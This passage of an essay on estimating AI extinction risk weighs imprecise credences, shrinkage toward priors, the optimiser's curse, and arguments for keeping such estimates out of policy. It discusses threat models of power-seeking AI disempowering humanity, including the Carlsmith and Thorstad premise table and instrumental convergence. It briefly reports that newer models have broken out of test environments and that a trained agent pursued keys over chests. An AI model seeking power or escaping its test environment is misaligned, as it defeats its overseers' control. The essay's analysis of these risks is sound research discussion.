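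Now suppose that Sally's range for H is 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50 in expectation, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility lets her refuse A and then refuse B. If she refuses both, she ends up with nothing, although accepting both would have earned her $5 for certain.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is for Sally to bet as though her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of her range. But she would then have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and evidence too vague to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 can hardly justify a price of exactly $45. The midpoint also depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which makes the measure in the earlier example look well worth its cost. On a scale where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, the midpoint is 1%,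 and the measure is barely worth its cost.

Another suggestion is that refusing A narrows Sally's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she will want B. Elga replies that choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket would then make a person confident of rain, although the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Sally could also plan to accept B if she refuses A, or follow a rule against refusing both. Elga objects that B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not she was offered A. Since she cares only about those payoffs, he sees no reason why an earlier offer of A should affect whether refusing B is rational.

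Some defenders of ranges accept that Sally may refuse both bets. Levi thought she need not use the same function for both decisions, and Mahtani mentions Sarah Moss's suggestion that Sally may change her mind between them. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

Chandler's better reply is that Elga values bet A as though it were the only bet. Sally knows that B is coming, so the value of accepting A depends on what she will do next. Suppose she follows maximin. If she refuses A, bet B on its own has a worst expected value of −$7.50, so she will refuse that too and get nothing. If she accepts A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone has a worst expected value of −$5, so she will accept B. She foresees that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts both bets.

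Chandler proves that maximin never leads Sally to refuse both bets, whatever her range, as long as she is sure that she will choose rationally, remember her first choice and keep the same opinion of H. Mahtani reports that Elga acknowledged in 2012 that several rules avoid the objection when Sally looks ahead in this way. But Chandler also proves that E-admissibility and maximality don't avoid it, because they permit Sally to refuse both bets even when she meets these conditions.

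People who prefer the permissive rules can supplement them with a reason to accept A. Michael St Jules gave one in a reply to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026), a forum post summarizing Elga's article. He said that Sally should accept A because she can then be certain of not refusing both. If she refuses A and can't guarantee that she will accept B, she risks missing the $5 for no benefit she can identify. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that a permissive rule is incomplete on its own.

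Elga's objection therefore counts against using a wide range to judge each decision separately, but it doesn't show that wide ranges are irrational. A ministry that can't say how likely human-level AI is by 2035 could realistically reject one programme that would help if it arrives by then and another that would help if it doesn't, even if funding both would certainly leave the country better off.

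### Dilation and failure to learn

A person with a credal set normally learns by updating each probability function in it separately, which can have strange results. Suppose Clara's range for some claim P is 0.1 to 0.8. A friend who knows whether P is true takes a fair coin and paints over both sides. The friend then writes "P" on one side and "not P" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. Clara knows all this, and before the toss her credence in heads is exactly 0.5.

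The coin lands with "P" showing. It landed heads if P is true and tails if P is false, so Clara must now be exactly as confident of heads as she is of P. A function that gave P 0.1 now gives heads 0.1, and one that gave P 0.8 now gives heads 0.8, so her credence in heads has spread from 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8. If "not P" had come up, it would have spread to a range of 0.2 to 0.9. This spreading is called dilation, and Clara knew before the toss that it would happen whichever side came up.

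Joyce's defence, as Mahtani explains it, is that the writing is evidence about the coin. If P were "Clara has won the lottery", seeing "P" would be a strong sign that the coin had landed tails. When Clara has no settled opinion about P, she can't tell whether the writing favours heads or tails, and her new range reflects this.

Dilation can still cause problems in decision-making. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, considers a bet that wins $100 if the painted coin lands heads and loses $90 otherwise. Before seeing the coin, Clara expects to gain $5 from the bet, but after seeing it she may refuse to bet. One version of maximality permits her to pay a small sum to bet without looking. The statistician I. J. Good proved that people with precise credences who maximise expected value never pay to avoid free evidence. Molinari replies that Clara can still value evidence in a weaker sense,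 because she can treat her better-informed self as an expert. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have shown that another version of maximality always permits accepting free evidence.

With the widest possible range, a person may be unable to learn at all. Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Someone draws a marble at random, notes its colour and puts it back. Drawing a green marble is ten times as likely if all the marbles are green, so each green draw multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by ten. But a person who starts with a narrower range for "all green", such as 10% to 80%, will have a range of about 99.1% to 99.98% after three green draws.

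A person who starts with a range of 0 to 1 will never narrow it, however many green marbles turn up, because some function in the set will have started low enough to still be near 0. After six green marbles, a function that started at one in a million reaches 50%, but a function that started at one in a trillion has only reached one in a million. Rinard points out that the range would still be 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles, and that excluding 0 and 1 themselves doesn't help.

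*Does non-measurability favour imprecision?* (Dorr, 2023) describes a case in which evidence makes an estimate stated as a range worse. A fair coin decides which of two spinning devices a person receives. One lights a lamp on a third of spins, on average. The other is so irregular that the lamp has no definite chance of lighting, so the person gives it a range of 0 to 1. In 30 spins, the lamp lights ten times, the proportion expected from the ordinary device. Dorr thinks the person should obviously become more confident of having that device. But the range allows for the irregular device having been almost certain to produce this exact sequence, so the lower probability of having the ordinary one falls from 0.5 to nearly zero.

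These cases are a strong argument against using a range of 0 to 1 to express ignorance, but a much weaker one against using narrower ranges. Someone who says the risk from AI could literally be anything can't also say that a good safety result should reassure people. A person who starts with a range of 0.1% to 10% can learn from evidence, though the range may widen first. For example, evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would move the range to between 0.2% and 18%.

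### Where the range should end

Carr argues that ranges are as arbitrary as the precise credences they replace. If the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of 0.44 over 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a range of 0.2 to 0.8 over one of 0.2 to 0.80001.

A defender of ranges could call both of these ranges reasonable, but that would undo the argument for ranges, because a defender of precise credences can equally call both 0.44 and 0.45 reasonable. Using a range of 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown would make almost every uncertain belief maximally vague. The most natural answer is to blur the edges of the range, giving the credence functions near the middle more weight than those near the ends. Carr then asks what the weights mean. If they measure how well each function fits the evidence, they look just like a person's credences about which credence the evidence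 supports, and the person no longer needs a credal set.

Carr holds that a person with poor evidence can have a precise credence and be unsure whether it is the right one. A researcher could say, "My credence is 5%, but I can't tell whether the evidence supports 5% rather than 1% or 15%." Carr adds that a person with a credence of 0.5 in heads isn't claiming that the coin is fair, because their doubt about the coin shows in how readily new tosses would change the credence.

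Carr also denies that unclear evidence calls for an unclear belief. Suppose someone promises you £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and you turn up in a pair that is only arguably neon yellow. It may be unclear whether they owe you the money, but they don't have a duty to pay you in an unclear way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near you.

This is a strong objection to the claim that a perfect reasoner must have imprecise credences. It is less useful to someone who has to publish an estimate, because Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence to adopt. The psychological reason for giving ranges also still applies, since people who estimate AI risk are not perfect reasoners.

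Rinard thinks any particular endpoints are arbitrary too, but offers a more modest way to use them. A range can mean only that the values outside it are definitely not the person's credence, with nothing implied about the values inside. A person can then give a wide range to be safe or a narrower one to be more informative, and both can be accurate. This seems the best way to read most published ranges for AI risk, but it makes maximin hard to apply, because that rule depends entirely on an endpoint the speaker may have chosen out of caution.

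### Cluelessness and unawareness

The example so far assumes that the measure against the AI disaster has only one effect, but real measures have many, and some may be harmful. Slowing AI development in one country, for example, could reduce accidents there but let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Suppose the measure removes the original risk but creates a new risk of an equally large loss, with a probability between 0% and 12%. The measure's expected loss is now between 1 and 13, while the expected loss from doing nothing is still between 0.1 and 10. Maximin now requires doing nothing instead of taking the measure. If the two risks vary independently, E-admissibility and maximality permit either choice, and would still do so if the original risk were known to be at least 2%.

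The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls the general problem cluelessness. Even helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves thinks people can ignore such effects when they have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. It is harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to these harder cases. If the long-run effects of two donations have wide enough ranges, maximality permits either one, even if one would prevent malaria and the other would grant the wishes of seriously ill children.

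DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that there is a more basic problem. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, but people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, a condition he calls unawareness. He also doubts that intuition accounts for the missing futures precisely enough to be a good guide. He concludes that impartial altruists, who try to count the effects on everyone at every time, can't say which of their strategies is best. This conclusion doesn't rule out other reasons for acting, such as a duty to be honest.

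Grilo isn't concerned about this argument because it relies on imprecise credences, and he agrees with Elga that credences should be precise. But Elga allows that more than one precise credence may be rational on the same evidence. Two careful people could then put the risk in the original example at 0.5% and 5%, and disagree about the measure without either having made a mistake. A precise credence would give each of them an answer but little reason to trust it. St Jules similarly asked whether treating Sally's two situations differently was any worse than picking numbers merely because they came to mind.

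Another reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, because nobody knows which way they point. This is reasonable when the possibilities are symmetrical. But having no idea which of two piles of stones is heavier isn't the same as thinking that they balance exactly. Someone who thought they balanced would conclude that adding a pebble to one pile made it the heavier one, but someone who had barely glanced at the piles still wouldn't know which was heavier.

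A more promising objection is that unawareness affects ordinary decisions too. Nobody can list every way eating a sandwich might end badly, yet people don't suspend judgment about whether to eat one. Someone who accepts the argument from unawareness can answer that people understand sandwiches fairly well and have eaten many of them safely, whereas nobody has a record of steering the distant future. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it is hard to say at what point a best guess becomes worthless.

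Where a decision falls on this scale depends partly on which effects the person wants to count. The argument from unawareness is a serious challenge to anyone who claims that reducing AI risk has the best consequences over the whole future. It has much less force against someone who wants to protect people alive today. The effects on them are nearer and easier to list, so a range for those effects is more likely to favour one option throughout.

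## The case for discounting

Readers have to decide how far to trust an estimate, whether it is a single figure or a range. People who favour discounting treat a rough estimate as one piece of evidence, to combine with what readers already had reason to believe.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who valued a donation by multiplying several guesses together. They admitted the result was very rough, but thought they could take it literally because it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky objected that this lets a wild guess outrank solid knowledge. Suppose a passer-by can save a drowning child but would ruin a $1,000 suit, and guesses that donating $1,000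 to medical research would save two lives. If the passer-by takes the guess at face value, they should leave the child and donate the money.

People usually handle this better with online reviews. Most would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average rating of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

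Most estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky assumed that the reader's prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the consequences at GiveWell's request. The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance. In the shrinkage formula given earlier, the weight on the estimate is therefore

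*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²),

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the prior and *n* is the noise, the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

Karnofsky had in mind quantities such as lives saved. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the formula is easier to apply to their log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 0.1% has −6.91.

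Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%. A reader allows for noise of 2, which means that the researcher's odds could easily be seven times too high or too low. The reader's own prior is 0.1%, with a spread of 1.5. The weight is 2.25 / (2.25 + 4) = 0.36, and the adjusted log-odds are

−6.91 + 0.36 × (−2.20 + 6.91) = −5.21,

or a probability of about 0.5%. That is five times the reader's prior but only about a twentieth of the researcher's figure. The table shows what happens to the same 10% estimate, with the same noise, when readers start with different priors.

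| Reader's prior | Spread of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.36 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.69 | 5.0% |

These four readers agree about how unreliable the researcher is, but their conclusions still differ by a factor of almost ten. They depend heavily on the prior, which may rest on evidence as thin as the estimate's. Karnofsky admitted that priors are hard to justify. He believed that BeerAdvocate had once added more than ten average-rating reviews per beer, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. The site's average rating could at least be calculated, whereas nobody knows the average value of a charitable donation, or which donations to average over. The choice of reference class is just as open for extinction through AI. Karnofsky also said that he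 trusted his intuitions more than his formal model.

The size of the noise is also a matter of judgement. Tests on questions with known answers can show how large an expert's errors are on those questions, but not on extinction. Some evidence suggests that a noise of 2 may be far too small. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a survey of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction through AI by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answer as a "1-in-X" chance. Their median was 1 in 30 million. These were members of the public, who may have had no settled opinion, but changing how the question was asked changed the median by a factor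 of 600,000.

Readers also risk discounting twice. Shrinkage suits an estimate calculated without the reader's background knowledge. But if the researcher's 10% is a considered credence, it may already include a low prior and doubts about the argument. The reader can still discount it because the researcher may have weighed these badly, but can't assume that the researcher forgot them.

Karnofsky had also met people who argued that charities working on sudden human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He replied that larger claims tend to be noisier. Suppose a donor's prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of *X* with a standard error of *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.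 This result depends on a prior that treats enormous effects as almost impossible. The size of the loss from extinction is fairly clear, since everyone alive would die, so the discount makes more sense for claims about what an intervention would achieve, such as Gowers's supposition that mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1%.

### The optimiser's curse

Comparing several estimates and picking the highest introduces another error. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high. Luke Muehlhauser illustrates this effect, the optimiser's curse, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* with a set of options whose true value is 0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates will average 0.85 and the highest of ten 1.54.

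The effect is larger when probability estimates could be wrong by a factor of seven, which corresponds to a noise of 2 in log-odds. If ten threats to humanity each carried a risk of 0.1%, and someone estimated all ten with that much noise, the noise alone would determine which threat ranked first, and its estimate would typically be about 2%, or twenty times too high.

Shrinking every estimate before comparing them removes this bias if the prior and the assumed noise are right. Coverage Critic (2019) lists Karnofsky's adjustment among the proposed solutions, although Karnofsky didn't mention the optimizer's curse directly.

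It is hard to say how much the curse has inflated estimates of AI risk. AI gets attention partly because people who compared threats ranked it near the top, and journalists prefer striking figures, so a reader who hears one estimate out of hundreds should ask why that one reached them. But the curse is weak when the threats differ greatly in size, and an error that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change their order. Selection can also make a risk look too small. A company that commissioned five safety analyses and published the most reassuring one would probably give the public too low an estimate.

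### When the argument itself may be wrong

Shrinkage treats an estimate as a measurement with some error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a different problem, that the whole argument behind an estimate may be unsound. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is correct. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is

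P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and their argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance given such a flaw, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

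A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Calculations fail even in high-stakes work. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric. In an estimate of AI risk, the arithmetic is usually the easiest part to check. If a reader thinks the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 70% chance if the theory is, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 55% chance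 of being sound.

The formula can lower a large estimate as well. Suppose an argument implies a 90% risk, but it has a 50% chance of being sound and the risk would be 2% if it weren't. The total is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 46%. If the argument instead implies a 10% risk, the total is 5.05% if the risk would otherwise be 0.1%, and 15% if it would otherwise be 20%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate up or down, towards what the reader would believe without the argument.

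Ord and colleagues say that this adjustment matters most when the original estimate is tiny, and hardly changes an estimate of 10%. That is true if flaws are rare, as in their example, but not if the chance of a flaw is close to a half. They also point out that a second, independent argument makes an error less likely, because both arguments would have to fail. Two arguments for AI risk are not independent if they rely on the same assumption about how AI systems pursue goals.

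People can easily take the lesson about tiny estimates too far. titotal imagines a man, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he gives it a 5% chance. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed's ignorance is a good reason to distrust his reasoning, but not to think that supervolcanoes erupt often. The formula includes the risk if the argument fails, and that risk can still be very low.

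### Multiplying uncertain steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk that power-seeking AI systems would cause a catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed the report and gave his own probabilities for the same premises.

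| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
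| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's total is lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of more than 200,000, though Thorstad was more confident that the technology would arrive. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of alignment, where they differ by a factor of 400, and from whether the problem would grow until humans lost all power, where they differ by a factor of 80. Readers can't see this from the totals alone, which is a good reason to publish the steps.

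Multiplication also compounds small errors. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities were 1.2 times too high, his total would be about three times too high. An estimate can just as easily come out too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was to ignore the connections between the stages. A candidate who gets through the early stages has shown unexpected strength, so his chances in the later ones should rise well above 50%. Carlsmith correctly allows for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier ones, but it takes some imagination to suppose that four unlikely things have happened and then judge the fifth.

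The AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but considered that number "much too low". One of his worries was that survival may also need several things to go right. If it needed three, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, the risk of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A risk estimate built from many steps therefore tends to be lower when the steps lead to disaster than when they lead to safety. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%.

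Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, reworked the six-step approach in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for an essay contest. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking them to suppose that human-level AI had already arrived. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from AI out of human control. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the six answers, 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by multiplying all the odds together, taking the appropriate root and converting the result back into a probability.

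A smaller example shows why the headline estimate fell so far. Suppose Dana thinks a catastrophe needs two steps, and that each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, independently of the other. The risk is then equally likely to be 81%, 9%, 9% or 1%. The average is 25%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%, and the median is 9%.

All three figures summarise the same beliefs, but only the average is Dana's credence. A ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth 25 cents to her, just as it would be if she were sure that each step had a 50% chance. Her uncertainty about the steps means that the risk is probably low, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. The 1.6% therefore describes something like a typical simulation, and the simple average of Bates's simulations was several times higher. Shrinkage in log-odds involves the same choice. The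 adjusted estimates of 0.5% and 2.5% for the reader with a 0.1% prior are medians, and the corresponding averages are about 1.1% and 6.7%.

There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's final answers, because a few high estimates can't dominate the result. But Bates's simulations mixed different people's answers, so some of the totals may not represent anyone's view. Mixing also hides any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about every step. If half of a group gave 90% to both of Dana's steps and the other half gave 10% to both, the group's average total would be 41%, but mixing their answers would give an average of 25%.

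Bates emphasized the spread more than the 1.6%, and said that the results hold only if a catastrophe requires every step in the sequence. He didn't think a 1.6% risk was negligible, and compared it to a 1.6% chance of dying from donating bone marrow to a stranger. His more useful suggestion was to study questions such as how hard alignment will be, to find out whether the risk is very low or very high, instead of arguing about the average.

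### How low the default should be

Thorstad has a deeper objection to the argument for AI risk than his low numbers. He disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power because power is useful for almost anything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but denies that this shows what an AI system would do. Money would help him with many of his own goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

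Researchers have shown that training can produce unintended goals. One AI agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds. His test is evidence that language models can interpret instructions as people intend them, but it is much weaker evidence of how they will act, especially since newer models have broken out of their test environments.

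Thorstad also considers a theorem showing that, in simplified decision problems, most ways of assigning values to the possible outcomes favour keeping options open over shutting down. He objects that counting possible values doesn't show which ones a system is likely to have. Someone who could help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of available crimes doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the theorem alone, but it doesn't settle how reliably training will produce a similarly decent system.

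Thorstad asks for arguments strong enough to justify the attention that governments now give to AI risk. He doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe, and none of this proves that it is. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he argues that if a claim is implausible to begin with and nobody has offered much evidence for it, people's credence in it should stay low. He says very low probabilities are common, because countless detailed stories about the future exclude one another. For example, he would happily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever.

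The essay was partly a reply to the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had argued that doubt about a model is no reason to feel safe. Even if a model that implies little is at stake deserves 99% credence, he reasoned, the remaining 1% may involve an enormous loss. Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that his percentages were only illustrations, and that he found the carol story far less credible than the claim they were debating, which was that humanity faces a high risk of extinction now but will become very safe if it survives the next few centuries.

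Yetter-Chappell's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't supply the 1%, as Thorstad points out. How low the default probability should be depends largely on how specific the claim is. The hypothesis they discussed combines high risk today, a steep fall in that risk, and perhaps a million years of safety, so a very low default is reasonable. "AI causes a catastrophe this century" is much less specific and could come true in many ways, including some that don't depend on instrumental convergence.

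The formula for flawed arguments shows how much confidence a very low estimate requires. Suppose a reader gives Carlsmith's argument a 10% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at his 5% if it is sound and at 0.01% if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure but still 5,000 times one in a million. To get below one in a million, the reader would have to give the argument less than a 1-in-50,000 chance of being sound. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt the argument, but few philosophical objections could justify being that sure it is wrong.

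## The case for withholding numbers

To discount an estimate, people have to make more estimates, and the evidence for those is usually thin too. Some critics conclude that people should leave out the original number.

That could mean that people shouldn't form a probability of extinction at all, that they may form one but shouldn't publish it, or that they may publish it but governments shouldn't base policy on it. Each claim needs its own argument, because a guess that is good enough for choosing a research topic may be a poor reason to ban a product. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), the essay Hickman was answering, is the most detailed critique, and it concerns only policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academic forecasts of extinction or ask forecasters to stop publishing.

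### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, because a probability isn't convincing on its own. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, but that none of these works for estimates of extinction risk from AI.

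Inductive estimates rely on similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20%. Similar cases are harder to find for political events. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

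Deduction from a trusted model can work without a precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The unknowns about AI concern technical progress and government, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

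That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is no substitute for past cases or a theory. They say it only spares the forecaster from explaining which of them the estimate relies on. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the possibility that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

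The essay makes a good case that all such estimates have weak support, but some have more support than others. The essay accepts that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and that past catastrophes can offer qualitative lessons. A forecaster who uses those lessons can at least show how they shaped the estimate.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster's good record might make up for a missing explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the skill may not carry over to a question so different from the ones the forecaster got right. Few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year, even from someone who had called many elections correctly.

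They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate small risks. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they assess, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G overstates the risk by reporting 1%.

For an event with a true probability *p* below 0.01, F's expected Brier score is better by (0.01 − *p*)². This averages 0.01²/3 over such events. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so F's average advantage is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003 per forecast. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so chance typically shifts the average of *N* scores by √(0.1/*N*). That shift shrinks to the size of F's advantage when *N* is about a trillion, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another standard measure.

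These figures are so large because F and G forecast different events, and one of them can get an easier or luckier set. In tournaments, everyone normally answers the same questions. F and G would then tie on 99% of them and differ only on those with true probabilities below 1%. Most of the luck would cancel out, and F would have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under either rule after roughly 100,000 questions, about a thousand of which would affect the comparison.

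Large overestimates are even easier to detect. If a forecaster accurately gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has a list of 300 events that resemble human extinction, so their objection that skill at forecasting other events may not carry over is still serious.

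Tournament organisers can avoid waiting for distant outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method that worked well for questions about Covid-19 policies. But this doesn't compare the forecasts with outcomes, and once a tournament has published its median, later forecasters have an obvious number to copy.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They also note that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens. They infer that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report one near the top, though they state more exactly in a footnote that the scoring rewards the mean. This part of the complaint fails because the mean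 is the forecaster's credence, as it was for Dana, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

The essay deliberately leaves out most reasons why estimates might be too low. It argues that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers, while their opponents don't. This standard is reasonable for judging a proposed ban but poor for finding out how large the risk is.

### Keeping estimates out of policy

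The case against using these estimates in policy rests on legitimacy as well as accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". Their main example is a ban on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would burden particular people and companies, and a government that justified it with a forecast would have to explain where the forecast came from.

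In a cost-benefit analysis, a weakly supported number can justify a drastic policy. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Many readers would call both risks small, yet they could justify very different policies. If the loss also includes everyone who might be born in the future, almost any probability makes AI the top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile because the reward is infinite.

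A commenter on the essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. If everyone expected governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the estimated risk of extinction by asteroid would be very low, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A p(doom) similarly includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Policymakers need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk, and they can't work that out from the overall probability.

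Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some kinds of risk, and that industries have used such demands to delay action, as with tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The tobacco comparison is imperfect because researchers in 1965 already had plenty of data on smokers. It shows how a company can exploit doubt about existing evidence, but it is less relevant to a danger that nobody has observed. Casper and colleagues think the first aim of regulation should be to find and study the risks, and they don't ask governments to trust p(doom).

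The appeal to legitimacy can also count against permitting advanced AI. Someone who reasonably rejects the belief that advanced AI is safe still has to live with the consequences if a company builds it. A government that permits this has also acted on a controversial belief, unless it can show why only those who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend policies, but ones that suit a range of risk estimates and would be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". It is fair to ask that these policies also help if the risk is high. Their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists several measures that could meet both conditions, including early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection.

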